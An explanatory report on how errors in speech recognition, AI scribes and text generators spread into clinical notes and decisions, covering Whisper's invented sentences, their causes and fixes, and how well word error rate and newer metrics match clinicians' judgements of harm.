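# How errors in speech recognition, chatbots and text generators affect people's decisions and trust

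## What speech and language components do, and what counts as a failure

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts speech into text. A text generator writes prose in response to an instruction or a document, and a chatbot is a text generator that people use through conversation. All of these programs make mistakes. For example, a speech recogniser may leave out a word, and a text generator may make a statement that its source doesn't support. In many uses, a person reads the output before it has any effect, so the harm from a mistake depends partly on the software and partly on whether that person notices it.

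Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, divided AI applications by how much the AI controls. In a driverless car or an aircraft autopilot, AI largely controls the whole system. Speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots are components that do one job inside a larger process, and people are involved most of the time. An autopilot's failure can kill someone directly, while a wrong transcript has no effect until somebody acts on it. Hong and colleagues still considered component reliability important because it affects the validity of decisions and users' experience. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, cite an early case in which the mistranslation of an innocuous social media post led to a person's arrest.

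The two groups have since become harder to tell apart, because the same language model can now serve in either. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, distinguish assistants, which produce advice or text while a user stays involved in decisions, from agents, which call other software and change files or physical surroundings themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that agents give people less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm. Here, a component is an AI module whose output a person or another module uses and which does not control the whole system.

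### From speech to decision

In 2016 a doctor dictated a line for a hospital note: "Oxycodone 5 mg oral q4h PRN for pain." Oxycodone is an opioid, "q4h" means every four hours, and "PRN" means as needed. The speech recogniser left out "PRN", the professional transcriptionist who corrected the text did not restore it, and the doctor signed the note. The line now read as an instruction to take the drug every four hours, whether or not the patient was in pain. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) found the error when they compared 217 notes with the original recordings for *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They studied documents, so any effect on the patient is unknown.

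That chain had a recogniser and two human readers. A newer kind of product, the AI scribe, records the whole consultation and drafts the note, so a text generator comes between the transcript and the doctor. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the scribe's stages, which the oxycodone sentence can illustrate.

The first component is the microphone. If the doctor turns away while saying "as needed", or a chair scrapes over the words, the microphone may not pick them up clearly enough to use. It also cannot record anything the doctor thinks or sees but does not say aloud. At this stage, nobody in the room has any text to check.

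The recogniser then converts the sound into a transcript by choosing words that fit both the signal and the patterns of language in its training data. It can drop a word, as it did with "PRN". It can also replace one word with another. In another of the notes from 2016, Rapamune, a drug that prevents organ rejection, became Verapamil, a heart drug, at the same dose. It can also insert a word, as when it added "no" before "distal" in "There is distal biliary obstruction observed", which changed the finding from a blocked bile duct to a clear one. The software may also label the speakers, and a wrong label can turn the doctor's question about a symptom into the patient's report of having it. Someone with the recording could catch all of these errors, but in the workflow Kuhn describes, the doctor's review comes only after the next stage.

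At that stage a language model turns the transcript into a draft note, working from the transcript alone. It can drop "as needed" while condensing a correct transcript, or add a sentence that often follows such a prescription, such as "The patient reported no side effects," when nobody mentioned side effects. The draft reads smoothly either way, and Kuhn warns that fluent prose may discourage readers from checking closely enough to find the error.

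The doctor who was in the room is now the person best placed to notice an error in the note, provided they review it while their memory is fresh. In the 2016 sample, the median time between the return of a corrected text and the doctor's signature was about 23 hours, and the longest was 146 days. A nurse or another doctor who reads the signed note later was not there and can only question a line that looks odd. A mistaken entry for oxycodone every four hours looks normal, so they may decide to give it.

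### Kinds of error

For transcripts, the standard way of counting compares the output with a correct text, word by word. A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra one. The word error rate is their sum divided by the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

The oxycodone line has eight words, so losing "PRN" gives a WER of one in eight, or 12.5%. Writing "orally" for "oral" would give the same WER because the formula gives every error the same weight, as *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven recognisers on English messages that one person read aloud in a quiet room. With default settings, WER ranged from 6.9% to 13.6%. Some of these errors were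 differences in formatting, such as "seven" in place of "7".

Generated text needs other terms, because a summary is supposed to differ from its source. A hallucination is fluent output with no basis in the audio, document or facts it should reflect, such as a description of a physical examination that never took place. An omission is something that mattered in the input but is missing from the output, so identifying one requires judgement. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, explains that a transcript should be faithful to what people said, while a clinical record requires deciding what can safely be left out. A note can leave out small talk, for example, but leaving out an allergy is a failure. According to *Beyond human ears*, a 2025 article on AI scribes, some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations while others include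 omissions and clinical inconsistencies, so a published rate of 1% to 3% means little without its definition.

Reliability also depends on purpose. Tan and colleagues use the definition from the engineering body IEEE, which is the degree to which a system performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period. Under this definition, a system can fail only if its function has been specified. A component failure is therefore an output that is wrong, invented or incomplete in a way that matters for its use. In the hospital notes, "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial" is a recognition error that would mislead hardly anyone. Zhou and colleagues called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how a reader interprets the note, and 468 of the 8,161 errors in the raw transcripts, about 6%, were significant in this sense.

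Pan and colleagues argue that when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and then abstains or passes the case to a person, this should count as reliable behaviour. It takes the person some time, but it also shows them where to look.

### How errors travel

An error propagates when it passes from one stage to the next, up to a record, a judgement or a decision. In *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken factual questions in Telugu, a recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounded similar. A language model answered "fungus" when given the correct text, but "heat" when given the faulty transcript. Across the test, 11.9% of questions got worse answers from the transcripts than from correct text, and 4.8% got better ones. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that an error in even one written character could change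 the question. A model that took the audio directly, with no transcript, did better on noisy speech than a recogniser and language model in sequence.

Errors can also change as they pass from one component to the next. *SAUCE* (2026) follows a Spanish telephone call through recognition, translation and summary. In the call, a man named Carlos did not receive assistance. In the summary produced with translation errors alone, he did not receive attention. In the summary produced with recognition errors as well, he showed a lack of interest. This last version wrongly blames Carlos, but a reader would have no reason to suspect a transcription error because the sentence is grammatical and plausible.

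But many errors do not affect later output. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews two competitions in transcribing group conversations. The organisers had a language model summarise short office meetings from each competitor's transcript. Error rates, which included words credited to the wrong speaker, ranged from about 11% to about 70%, yet the summaries received broadly similar scores. Scores dropped clearly only in an artificial test in which the organisers deleted half of all the words at random. The scores came from automatic measures of general quality, which could easily miss one wrong fact, and the measure of factual consistency did get moderately worse as transcripts did. Still, the result suggests that a bad transcript does not always produce a bad summary. This is probably because people in a meeting return to the main point several times,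 whereas a dose or the key word of a question may occur only once.

A chain can fail even when no component appears to have failed on its own. Pan and colleagues give an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and takes the wrong action.

### What a reviewer lets through

A reviewer is a person who sees a component's output and can correct it before it takes effect. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer lets through. The joint failure rate is the share of all cases in which the result is wrong after review.

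The hospital notes give rough values for both. Of the 217 notes, 138 contained at least one clinically significant error after speech recognition, 32 after transcriptionists edited them, and 17 after doctors signed them. The transcriptionists therefore missed about 23% of the faulty notes, and the doctors missed about 53% of those that remained. The joint failure rate was 17 in 217, or 8%. These miss rates are upper estimates because reviewers sometimes introduce errors of their own.

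The doctors' figure looks worse than it is, because a professional had already missed every error that reached them. But 16 signed notes give more direct evidence of hasty review. They still contained the rows of question marks that transcriptionists use to mark unintelligible words for the doctor to fill in. In three of these notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

For anyone who has to live with the result, the joint failure rate is the figure that counts, and it need not fall when the component improves. A component that errs in 10% of cases, with a reviewer who misses one error in ten, leaves 1% of results wrong. Cut the component's errors to 4% and let the reviewer relax until half of them pass, and 2% are wrong. (Estimating such rates from data takes more care than this multiplication, because an error that is hard for the software to avoid may also be hard for a person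 to see.)

### Trust and reliance

How closely people check a component's output depends partly on what they believe about the software, but they do not always act in line with that belief. Trust is a person's belief that the output can be depended on, while reliance is acting on the output, whatever the person believes about it. A doctor who does not trust an AI scribe still relies on it if she signs its drafts unread because the next patient is waiting. Her colleague may trust the same scribe but write every note by hand because the clinic has not approved the product.

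*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) treats "reliance without trust" as a separate situation, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. Researchers therefore cannot establish what people will do from a questionnaire about trust, or whether people trusted a system from a record of what they did, as *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues.

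Surveys offer some evidence that people commonly rely on AI without trusting it. In a 2025 survey of software developers, reported in ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% used or planned to use AI tools, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. Using a tool does not necessarily mean relying on it, though, since a programmer can test generated code before keeping it. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) covers reliance more directly. In a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, 46% were willing to trust AI, and in the part about work 66% reported relying on its output without evaluating its accuracy. The two percentages describe different groups, so they do not show how many people relied on AI without trusting it.

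People over-rely on a system when they act on a wrong output that they could have checked or rejected, and under-rely on it when they reject a correct one. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence themselves.

### Who does the checking

In hospitals, courts and newsrooms, a professional may review the output before it takes effect. This reviewer is trained, often remembers the original events, and is responsible for the result. Clinicians, for example, are responsible for the notes they sign, no matter who or what drafted them. Some errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) reports that an AI scribe turned pantoprazole, a drug against stomach acid, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Spotting other errors requires knowledge of the patient. In interviews for *Clinicians'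 rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), clinicians described a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Such reports include only the errors that someone caught.

In other settings, only the user can catch errors. In everyday dictation, the text goes straight into an email or message, and errors stay there unless the user finds them. There can be many. When Mansoor and colleagues, whose company works on dictation, tested whispered English, Zoom's recogniser left out 28% of the words and one of OpenAI's left out 1%, although the two had scored almost the same on normal speech. People who dictate can compare the text with what they meant to say. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually asks because they do not know the answer, so they have much less to check it against.

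Finally, some readers do not know that checking is needed. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 200 newspaper articles that detection software had flagged as partly or wholly AI-written, and found that 7 disclosed the use of AI. Readers cannot tell whether an editor carefully checked the other 193. A document can also pass from a reader who knows to check it to one who does not. A doctor is expected to review a scribe's draft before signing it, but the nurse who opens the record the next morning may not know that the note began as a scribe's draft.

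## Sentences invented by the Whisper speech recogniser

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. Anyone can download it and build it into a product. Fortune (2024) reported in October that people had downloaded one version over 4.2 million times in a month, and that Oracle and Microsoft offered Whisper on their cloud platforms. Whisper's transcripts are usually accurate, but they sometimes contain whole sentences that nobody spoke.

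### The test on speakers with aphasia

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened in the spring of 2023. They used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes people with aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder to speak. The interviewers had asked people to talk about their lives, retell a fairy tale or describe pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, averaging 10 seconds. Speakers with aphasia accounted for 5,335 segments and the control group for 7,805.

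The researchers ran every audio segment through Whisper twice, in April and May. Words that a person had said tended to come out the same both times, while invented text tended to change. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter," but the April transcript went on to describe combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the May transcript described dipping sticks in egg wash.

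A program picked out segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the person said. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Some of these contained a hallucination in only one run, so the rate for a single run was about 1.2%. Both figures are probably too low, because the method would miss any invented sentence that appeared identically in both runs.

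Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts to be harmful. They found violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes in 19%, made-up names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and false authority, such as a web address or thanks to viewers, in 8%. Some transcripts fell into more than one category. In one case, a speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The categories describe harm the text could do if someone relied on it, but the researchers did not study any actual decisions based on the transcripts.

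In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the researchers ran the 187 segments again and found hallucinations in only 12. Some improvement would be expected by chance because the segments had been chosen for their errors, but chance alone cannot explain the drop, since about two-thirds of them had produced hallucinations in both earlier runs.

### How silence becomes a sentence

Whisper's encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into numbers, and its decoder uses those numbers to write the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder scores every token in its vocabulary based on the sound and the tokens already written. In the simplest setting, the software writes the token with the highest score and repeats the process. One token marks the end of the transcript, and the software stops writing when that token scores highest.

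For a silent clip, the correct transcript is empty, so the end marker has to outscore every word at the first step. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, measured how close it came:

margin = score of the end marker − highest score of any word

The transcript stays empty only if this margin is above zero. In the Whisper models tested, the average margin was higher for clips without speech than for clips with speech, so the scores carried information about whether anyone was speaking. But even for clips without speech, the average margin was below zero, meaning that a word scored higher than the end marker on average.

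If the first word is "Thank", the next scores depend on that word as well as on the sound, and silence contains no evidence against "you". After "Thank you", a likely continuation is "for watching". Each word makes some continuations more likely, and the result is fluent because the decoder learned from fluent text. Borodin and colleagues also fed the models their own invented transcripts and found that the end marker still scored lower than another option at most of the later positions they measured.

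Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that Whisper wrote text for 40.3% of 301,317 sound files that contained no speech. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" were among the most common phrases. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that such phrases came from online videos in the training data. They cited a news report that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe YouTube videos, but this does not establish that OpenAI trained Whisper on them.

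Some other recognisers process sound in short slices and can label a slice without speech "blank". Borodin and colleagues tested recognisers on 630 clips without speech. One recogniser of this kind wrote words for 1.9% of the clips, compared with 77% for Whisper large-v3, the largest version of Whisper they tested. Others of this kind wrote words more often, one of them for 61% of the clips, but they usually produced short fragments instead of sentences.

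This mechanism may explain why people who pause longer are affected more often, since a long pause gives the decoder a stretch of sound without words. In the AphasiaBank recordings, an average of 41% of each segment from speakers with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for the control group. Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. In a statistical model that also accounted for factors such as age and number of words, segments with a larger share of silence were more likely to contain hallucinations, and the gap between 15% and 41% would raise the odds by about 28%. Pauses are therefore probably only part of the explanation, especially since segments with hallucinations contained only one or two percentage points more silence than other segments from the same group.

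### Other services and newer recognisers

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable hallucinations. The test was so small that, even with no failures, a service's true hallucination rate on such segments could be as high as about 1.6%, higher than Whisper's rate across the full collection. The researchers had also chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them, so the other services might have failed on different ones.

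The same team later published a larger comparison, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which ran 6,185 longer segments from AphasiaBank through Whisper and the same five competitors. They confirmed 56 hallucinations by Whisper, a rate of at least 0.9%, and found none by the other services. Of the 56, 53 came from speakers with aphasia. This is better evidence that Whisper was unusual, but only as of October 2023, when the transcripts were made.

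More recent work has found hallucinations in other companies' recognisers. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), paid annotators listened to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and marked any text that did not match the sound. All seven recognisers, including three from Nvidia, hallucinated on between 21% and 44% of the clips. These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed. Many of the invented words were harmless, such as "okay", but when the researchers had a language model rate Whisper large-v3's hallucinations, it classed more than a quarter as severely changing the meaning.

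Some newer recognisers connect a sound encoder to a general-purpose large language model. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that four of them hallucinated in about 0.014% of English test samples and in 0.3% to 0.4% of samples that mix languages. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), two other models had low hallucination rates on parliamentary speeches but rates of up to 20% on noisier telephone calls.

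Such large differences arise partly because many test collections leave out silence. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, searched several collections for clear failures, such as words written where nobody was speaking. He found them in 0.41% of clips from a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos trimmed to just the speech, and in 54.7% of clips from a collection of untrimmed YouTube audio. A low rate on a standard test may therefore not hold for a recording with long pauses.

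OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (July 2026) explains how to move to two newer models. Customers can give these models a list of words to expect, such as the names of medicines. The guide tells customers to check that the models do not insert listed words that nobody said, and to test what happens with empty audio. It gives no hallucination rates. Whisper is still widely used, and its large-v3 version alone is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, according to Zolkepli.

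### What a rate of 1% means for a whole recording

A rate of 1% per segment sounds low, but a long recording has many segments. If each segment has a 1% chance of a hallucination, and the chances are independent, then the probability of at least one in n segments is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

An hour-long interview divides into 360 ten-second segments. If each segment has a 1% chance of containing a hallucination, the expected number of hallucinations is 3.6, and the probability of at least one is about 97%. If 38% of hallucinations are harmful, the expected number of harmful ones is about 1.4, and the probability of at least one harmful hallucination is about 75%.

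Independence is an unrealistic assumption, because segments from one recording share a speaker, a microphone and a room. Suppose all the errors fall in one recording out of ten, at a rate of 10% per segment. The overall rate is still 1%, but nine of the ten recordings have no hallucinations and the tenth has about 36. The formula therefore probably overstates how many recordings are affected and understates how bad the worst ones are. The results from Mei and colleagues also suggest that errors cluster, since nearly all the hallucinations they found came from speakers with aphasia.

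### Reading a transcript without the recording

Readers can often correct a misheard word from context, such as "cereal" for "serial" in the hospital notes, but context may not reveal an invented sentence. One speaker in the AphasiaBank interviews described a girl who called her father to rescue a pet from a tree, and Whisper added, "That's my daughter." Someone who has only the text has no reason to suspect an error, as with the summary that wrongly blamed Carlos.

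Software that looks only at the text has the same problem. In the earnings-call study, Barański and colleagues tried to find hallucinations by using a language model to measure how improbable each transcript was. This method scored no higher than 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Some hallucinations are easy to spot because the recogniser keeps repeating the same phrase. In some better models, repetition makes up a smaller share of the invented text, so the errors are often harder to spot. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested recognisers on recordings with 30% of the sound blanked out. Repetition made up 86% of the words inserted by a small version of Whisper, 35% of those inserted by Whisper large-v3 and under 4% of those inserted by Qwen3, a newer recogniser.

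A person who has the recording can check a doubtful passage by listening to it, or by running it through a recogniser again to see whether the sentence changes. Software can also flag words that appear where a speech detector finds no speech, so a reviewer does not have to replay the whole recording. None of these checks is fully reliable. The best automatic detector in the earnings-call study, which used the recogniser's internal numbers, found 58.5% of the clips with hallucinations, and almost half of its alarms were false. Even people with the recording could not clearly make out the words in 14% of the clips. If someone deletes the recording, as a clinic might after a consultation, the transcript can only be checked against the memory of the people who were there.

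### Silence detection and other fixes

A common fix is to put a speech detector in front of the recogniser to keep silence and noise from reaching it. Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that one such detector, Silero, reduced the hallucination rate from 21.3% to 0.2%. Whisper's own setting for skipping silence reduced it only to 14.6%.

A speech detector can also discard real speech. When Mansoor and colleagues used the Silero detector to remove apparent silence before running Whisper, the word error rate on whispered English rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. A transcript may then omit whole phrases from a quiet speaker, and a reader without the recording cannot tell that anything is missing.

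Other researchers have changed the recogniser itself. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted the encoder's internal numbers while Whisper was running. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) retrained a few small parts of the decoder and reports over 80% fewer hallucinations on sound without speech and no loss of accuracy on speech. Borodin and colleagues tried adding a fixed amount to the score of the marker that ends a transcript.

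Zolkepli compared two ways of retraining Whisper. Versions that other developers had trained with extra non-speech sound wrote less during silence, but the quietest also left out many phrases that people had said. He therefore trained Whisper on silence and on recordings of the phrases it tends to invent, so it would learn to write "thank you for watching" only when someone says it. The table gives results for several of these fixes, but rows from different studies are not directly comparable because the tests used different clips and different versions of Whisper.

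| Fix | Clips without speech that produced text | Effect on real speech |
|---|---|---|
| Speech detector (Borodin and colleagues) | 96.2% → 1.3% | Rejected up to 10% of speech clips |
| Higher score for the end marker (Borodin and colleagues) | 96.2% → 24.3% | Left 7.4% of speech clips empty |
| Adjusting internal numbers (Aparin and colleagues) | 86.9% → 27.3% | Slightly higher word error rate |
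| Training with silence and spoken phrases (Zolkepli) | 61.9% → 2.4% | Recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, up from 69.8% |

Zolkepli's result is the most promising because both kinds of error fell. But his test of silence had only 42 clips. The retrained model still wrote words for 47.8% of a larger set of real recordings without voices.

Where a fix does remove real speech, whether it is worth using depends on which error does more harm. Borodin and colleagues compared fixes with a simple cost:

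cost = invented words per minute of non-speech + κ × deleted words per minute of speech

Here κ is the weight given to a deleted word relative to an invented one. The unmodified small version of Whisper invented 32.5 words and deleted 1.6 per minute. Raising the end marker's score changed these figures to 10.1 and 17.6. For a recording with equal amounts of speech and non-speech, this change reduces the total harm only if κ is below about 1.4, meaning that losing a real word does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as adding a false one.

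## Word error rate tested against clinicians' judgement of harm

WER measures how many words a transcript gets wrong, but people often use it to decide whether they can rely on the transcript. In medicine, researchers have tested whether WER suits that purpose by asking clinicians which errors would change their understanding of a patient.

### Equal scores, opposite meanings

Suppose a patient says "There is some extra bleeding", and two recognisers each get one word wrong. One writes "isn't" instead of "is", an error that *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example.

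| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | there | is | some | extra | bleeding |
| Transcript A | their | is | some | extra | bleeding |
| Transcript B | there | isn't | some | extra | bleeding |

Each transcript has one substitution, no deletions and no insertions, and the patient spoke five words:

WER of A = (1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 20%

WER of B = (1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 20%

Anyone reading transcript A will see past the spelling and know that the patient is bleeding. Transcript B reports the opposite.

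Before counting errors, researchers usually normalise both texts so that differences in format do not count. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2026) used a program that converts text to lower case, removes punctuation, turns number words into digits and expands contractions. It would change "isn't" to "is not", so transcript B would have an insertion instead of a substitution, but its WER would still be 20%.

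A transcript that reverses the meaning can get a lower word error rate (WER) than one that preserves it. *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a TED talk in which the speaker ended a twelve-word sentence with "you have not changed the story". One recogniser left out "not", and this single error gave a WER of 8.3%. Another kept "not" but added "Uh, well" at the start, which counted as two errors and gave a WER of 16.7%.

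### How clinicians rated real errors

Ellis and colleagues used 21 telephone calls in which an automated agent followed up patients after cataract surgery, and 21 mock consultations in general practice. Google's speech recogniser transcribed the calls and Deepgram's transcribed the consultations. From these they took 298 patient utterances whose transcripts differed from the correct text.

Two eye doctors compared the correct and automatic versions of each utterance, with the preceding turns for context. They judged whether someone who had only the automatic version would understand the patient's condition differently, and rated the change as none, minimal clinical impact or significant clinical impact. In the instructions' example of significant impact, an eye that is "not painful, just a bit gritty" is transcribed as painful. In the example of minimal impact, a social smoker also appears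 to vape.

WER was only weakly related to the doctors' labels. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. They left out filler words such as "um" for this analysis, which reduced the sample to 278 utterances. The table gives the size of tau for WER and some of the other 27 metrics they tested.

| Metric | What it compares | Tau with doctors' labels |
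|---|---|---|
| WER | Words | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | Word sequences | 0.13 |
| chrF | Letter sequences | 0.29 |
| BERTScore | Meaning, word by word | 0.23 |
| SBERT similarity | Meaning of the whole sentence | 0.32 |
| NLI XSmall | Whether each sentence implies the other | 0.42 |

Metrics that compare meaning generally did better, but even the best correlated only moderately with the doctors' labels. No metric could have reached a correlation of 1, because the doctors used just three labels while the metrics give many scores.

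WER was on average about 15 percentage points higher for utterances with significant impact than for those with none, but it could be misleading in individual cases. In one mock consultation, a patient reported shallow breathing, and the doctor asked about swollen lips and a closing throat, which can be signs of a dangerous allergic reaction. The patient answered "Not throat" and said the lips felt affected. The transcript had "not so", which no longer rules out the throat. This utterance had a WER of 12%, and the eye doctors rated the impact as significant. In another consultation, a patient who was asked about nausea said they had "been feeling fine", which was transcribed as "it's sitting fine". The WER was 33%, and the eye doctors saw no change in meaning. The transcript with the dangerous error scored better on all 28 metrics.

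The choice of utterances probably made WER seem a poorer guide to harm than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers removed every utterance that the recogniser had transcribed perfectly and added some with many errors, so the average WER was about 50%. A perfect transcript has a WER of zero and does no harm, so including such transcripts would probably have strengthened the relationship between WER and judged harm. The study is therefore better evidence about whether WER can separate harmful errors from harmless ones than about whether it can separate good transcripts from bad ones.

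### How far the two doctors agreed

Before discussing their answers, the two doctors had chosen the same label for 79% of the utterances. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, especially since "no change" was the most common label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ellis and colleagues report a kappa of 0.54, which implies a chance agreement of about 54%. The doctors' agreement was 25 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 46, and 25 divided by 46 is 0.54.

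This limits how precisely anyone can test a metric against the labels. If two doctors with similar training often disagree about whether an error matters, a metric that disagrees with one of them is not necessarily wrong. Most of the disagreements were between no impact and minimal impact, so the labels are more reliable for separating harmless errors from serious ones. The doctors later settled their disagreements in discussion, but two others might have settled them differently. Both of the doctors who labelled the errors were eye specialists, while 175 of the 298 utterances came from general practice.

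The labels also describe a reader's understanding, and the doctors had instructions to assume that nobody corrected the error. Whether a patient is harmed also depends on how often a reviewer catches such errors.

### An automated judge

Having doctors label every error is slow, so Ellis and colleagues tried to automate the task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model from Google. The model reads the correct and automatic transcripts of a conversation, explains how they differ and assigns one of the three labels.

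The researchers used a program called GEPA to improve the model's written instructions rather than retraining the model. GEPA tries the instructions on a few labelled examples at a time, gives the model feedback on its mistakes, and has it write better instructions. It then tests the new versions on other examples and keeps those that do well. The researchers used 218 utterances for this process, 30 to choose between versions, and 50 for the final test.

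During tuning, each answer earned or lost points:

| Doctors' label | Model says none | Model says minimal | Model says significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Minimal | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Significant | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Calling a serious error harmless scores 2.7 points less than the right answer, while calling a harmless error serious scores 2.2 points less. The scoring therefore slightly favours caution. A hospital that considered a missed error ten times as bad as a false alarm would need different values.

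On the 50 test utterances, the model's label matched the doctors' final label in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.82. The doctors' own initial labels matched the final ones in 94% and 80% of cases. The model's result is good, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 82% to 96%. Most errors in the study were harmless, so the test contained few serious ones. The test is therefore too little evidence for the paper's suggestion that the method could certify transcription systems as safe.

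Six of the ten authors work for Ufonia, the company whose automated service made the cataract calls. Ufonia could benefit from a cheap, accepted way to demonstrate safety. The team published its labels for the mock consultations, so other researchers can check that part of the work, but the cataract data remain private.

Like WER, the judge needs a correct transcript for comparison. It can help someone choose or test a recogniser, but it cannot alert a doctor to an error in a new consultation that nobody has transcribed by hand.

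### Counting only errors that change the meaning

The judge gives one label to a whole utterance, which may contain several errors. In October 2026, Gu and colleagues proposed the Semantic Impact Error Rate (SIER), which assesses each error separately and uses the same scale as WER.

A program lines up the correct and automatic texts and groups neighbouring differences into short segments. A language model then examines each segment alongside the ten utterances before and after it. It answers set questions about how the meaning changed and whether a reader could recover the intended meaning from the context. Fixed rules convert its answers into a label of "consequential" or "inconsequential". The version of SIER that corresponds most closely to WER is:

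SIER = word errors in consequential segments / words spoken

In the bleeding example, "their" would presumably be inconsequential and "isn't" consequential, so transcript A would have a SIER of 0% and transcript B 20%. Subtracting SIER from WER gives the rate of errors that the method classifies as harmless.

The researchers tested SIER on recordings of Mandarin lessons and English TED talks, using an error rate that counts Chinese characters and English words. A version of Whisper had an error rate of 24.4% and a SIER of 16.1%, so about two-thirds of its errors were in consequential segments. Qwen3-ASR had an error rate of 13.0% and a SIER of 6.1%, so just under half of its errors were in such segments. One commercial service had a lower error rate than another (9.6% against 11.1%) but a slightly higher SIER (3.6% against 3.4%).

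Five people also labelled a sample of 600 segments. The method flagged 83% of the segments that most of them considered consequential, and they agreed with 86% of its flags. When asked for a label directly, without the set questions, the same language model found only 73% of those segments. The questions seem to help, but the test included no medical conversations.

SIER also doesn't grade severity, so a wrong dose and a garbled anecdote count equally if both change the meaning. *Evaluating and Improving Automatic Speech Recognition using Severity* (Whetten and Kennington, 2023) had already tested severity-based measures on simulated consultations, and *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure with three levels. An error may change only the wording, what the reader understands, or what happens as a result, as when "depart at fifteen" becomes "depart at fifty". A transcript's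 score is based on its worst error, and all the others together can add less than a third of a level, so any number of stray fillers counts for less than one wrong departure time. A small model calculates the score, which takes less computation than using a large language model each time, but it was trained on labels produced by large language models.

A simpler approach is to count errors only in medical terms. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) does this with a fixed list of 19,373 names of drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. In a set of mock consultations, these terms made up only 2.7% of the words, so a recogniser could get many of them wrong and still have a low WER. MedASR, a recogniser designed for doctors' dictation, had a WER of 42.8% on these conversations, compared with 19.1% for a small version of Whisper, yet their error rates on medical terms were almost the same, at 24.5%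 and 23.4%. Anyone can reproduce such figures exactly, because no language model is involved. But "is" and "isn't" are not medical terms, so this measure would miss the error in transcript B.

### Where word error rate is still useful

WER also has the advantage of being reproducible. Two people who use the same texts and normalisation will get the same figure, and they don't need a doctor or a language model to judge the errors.

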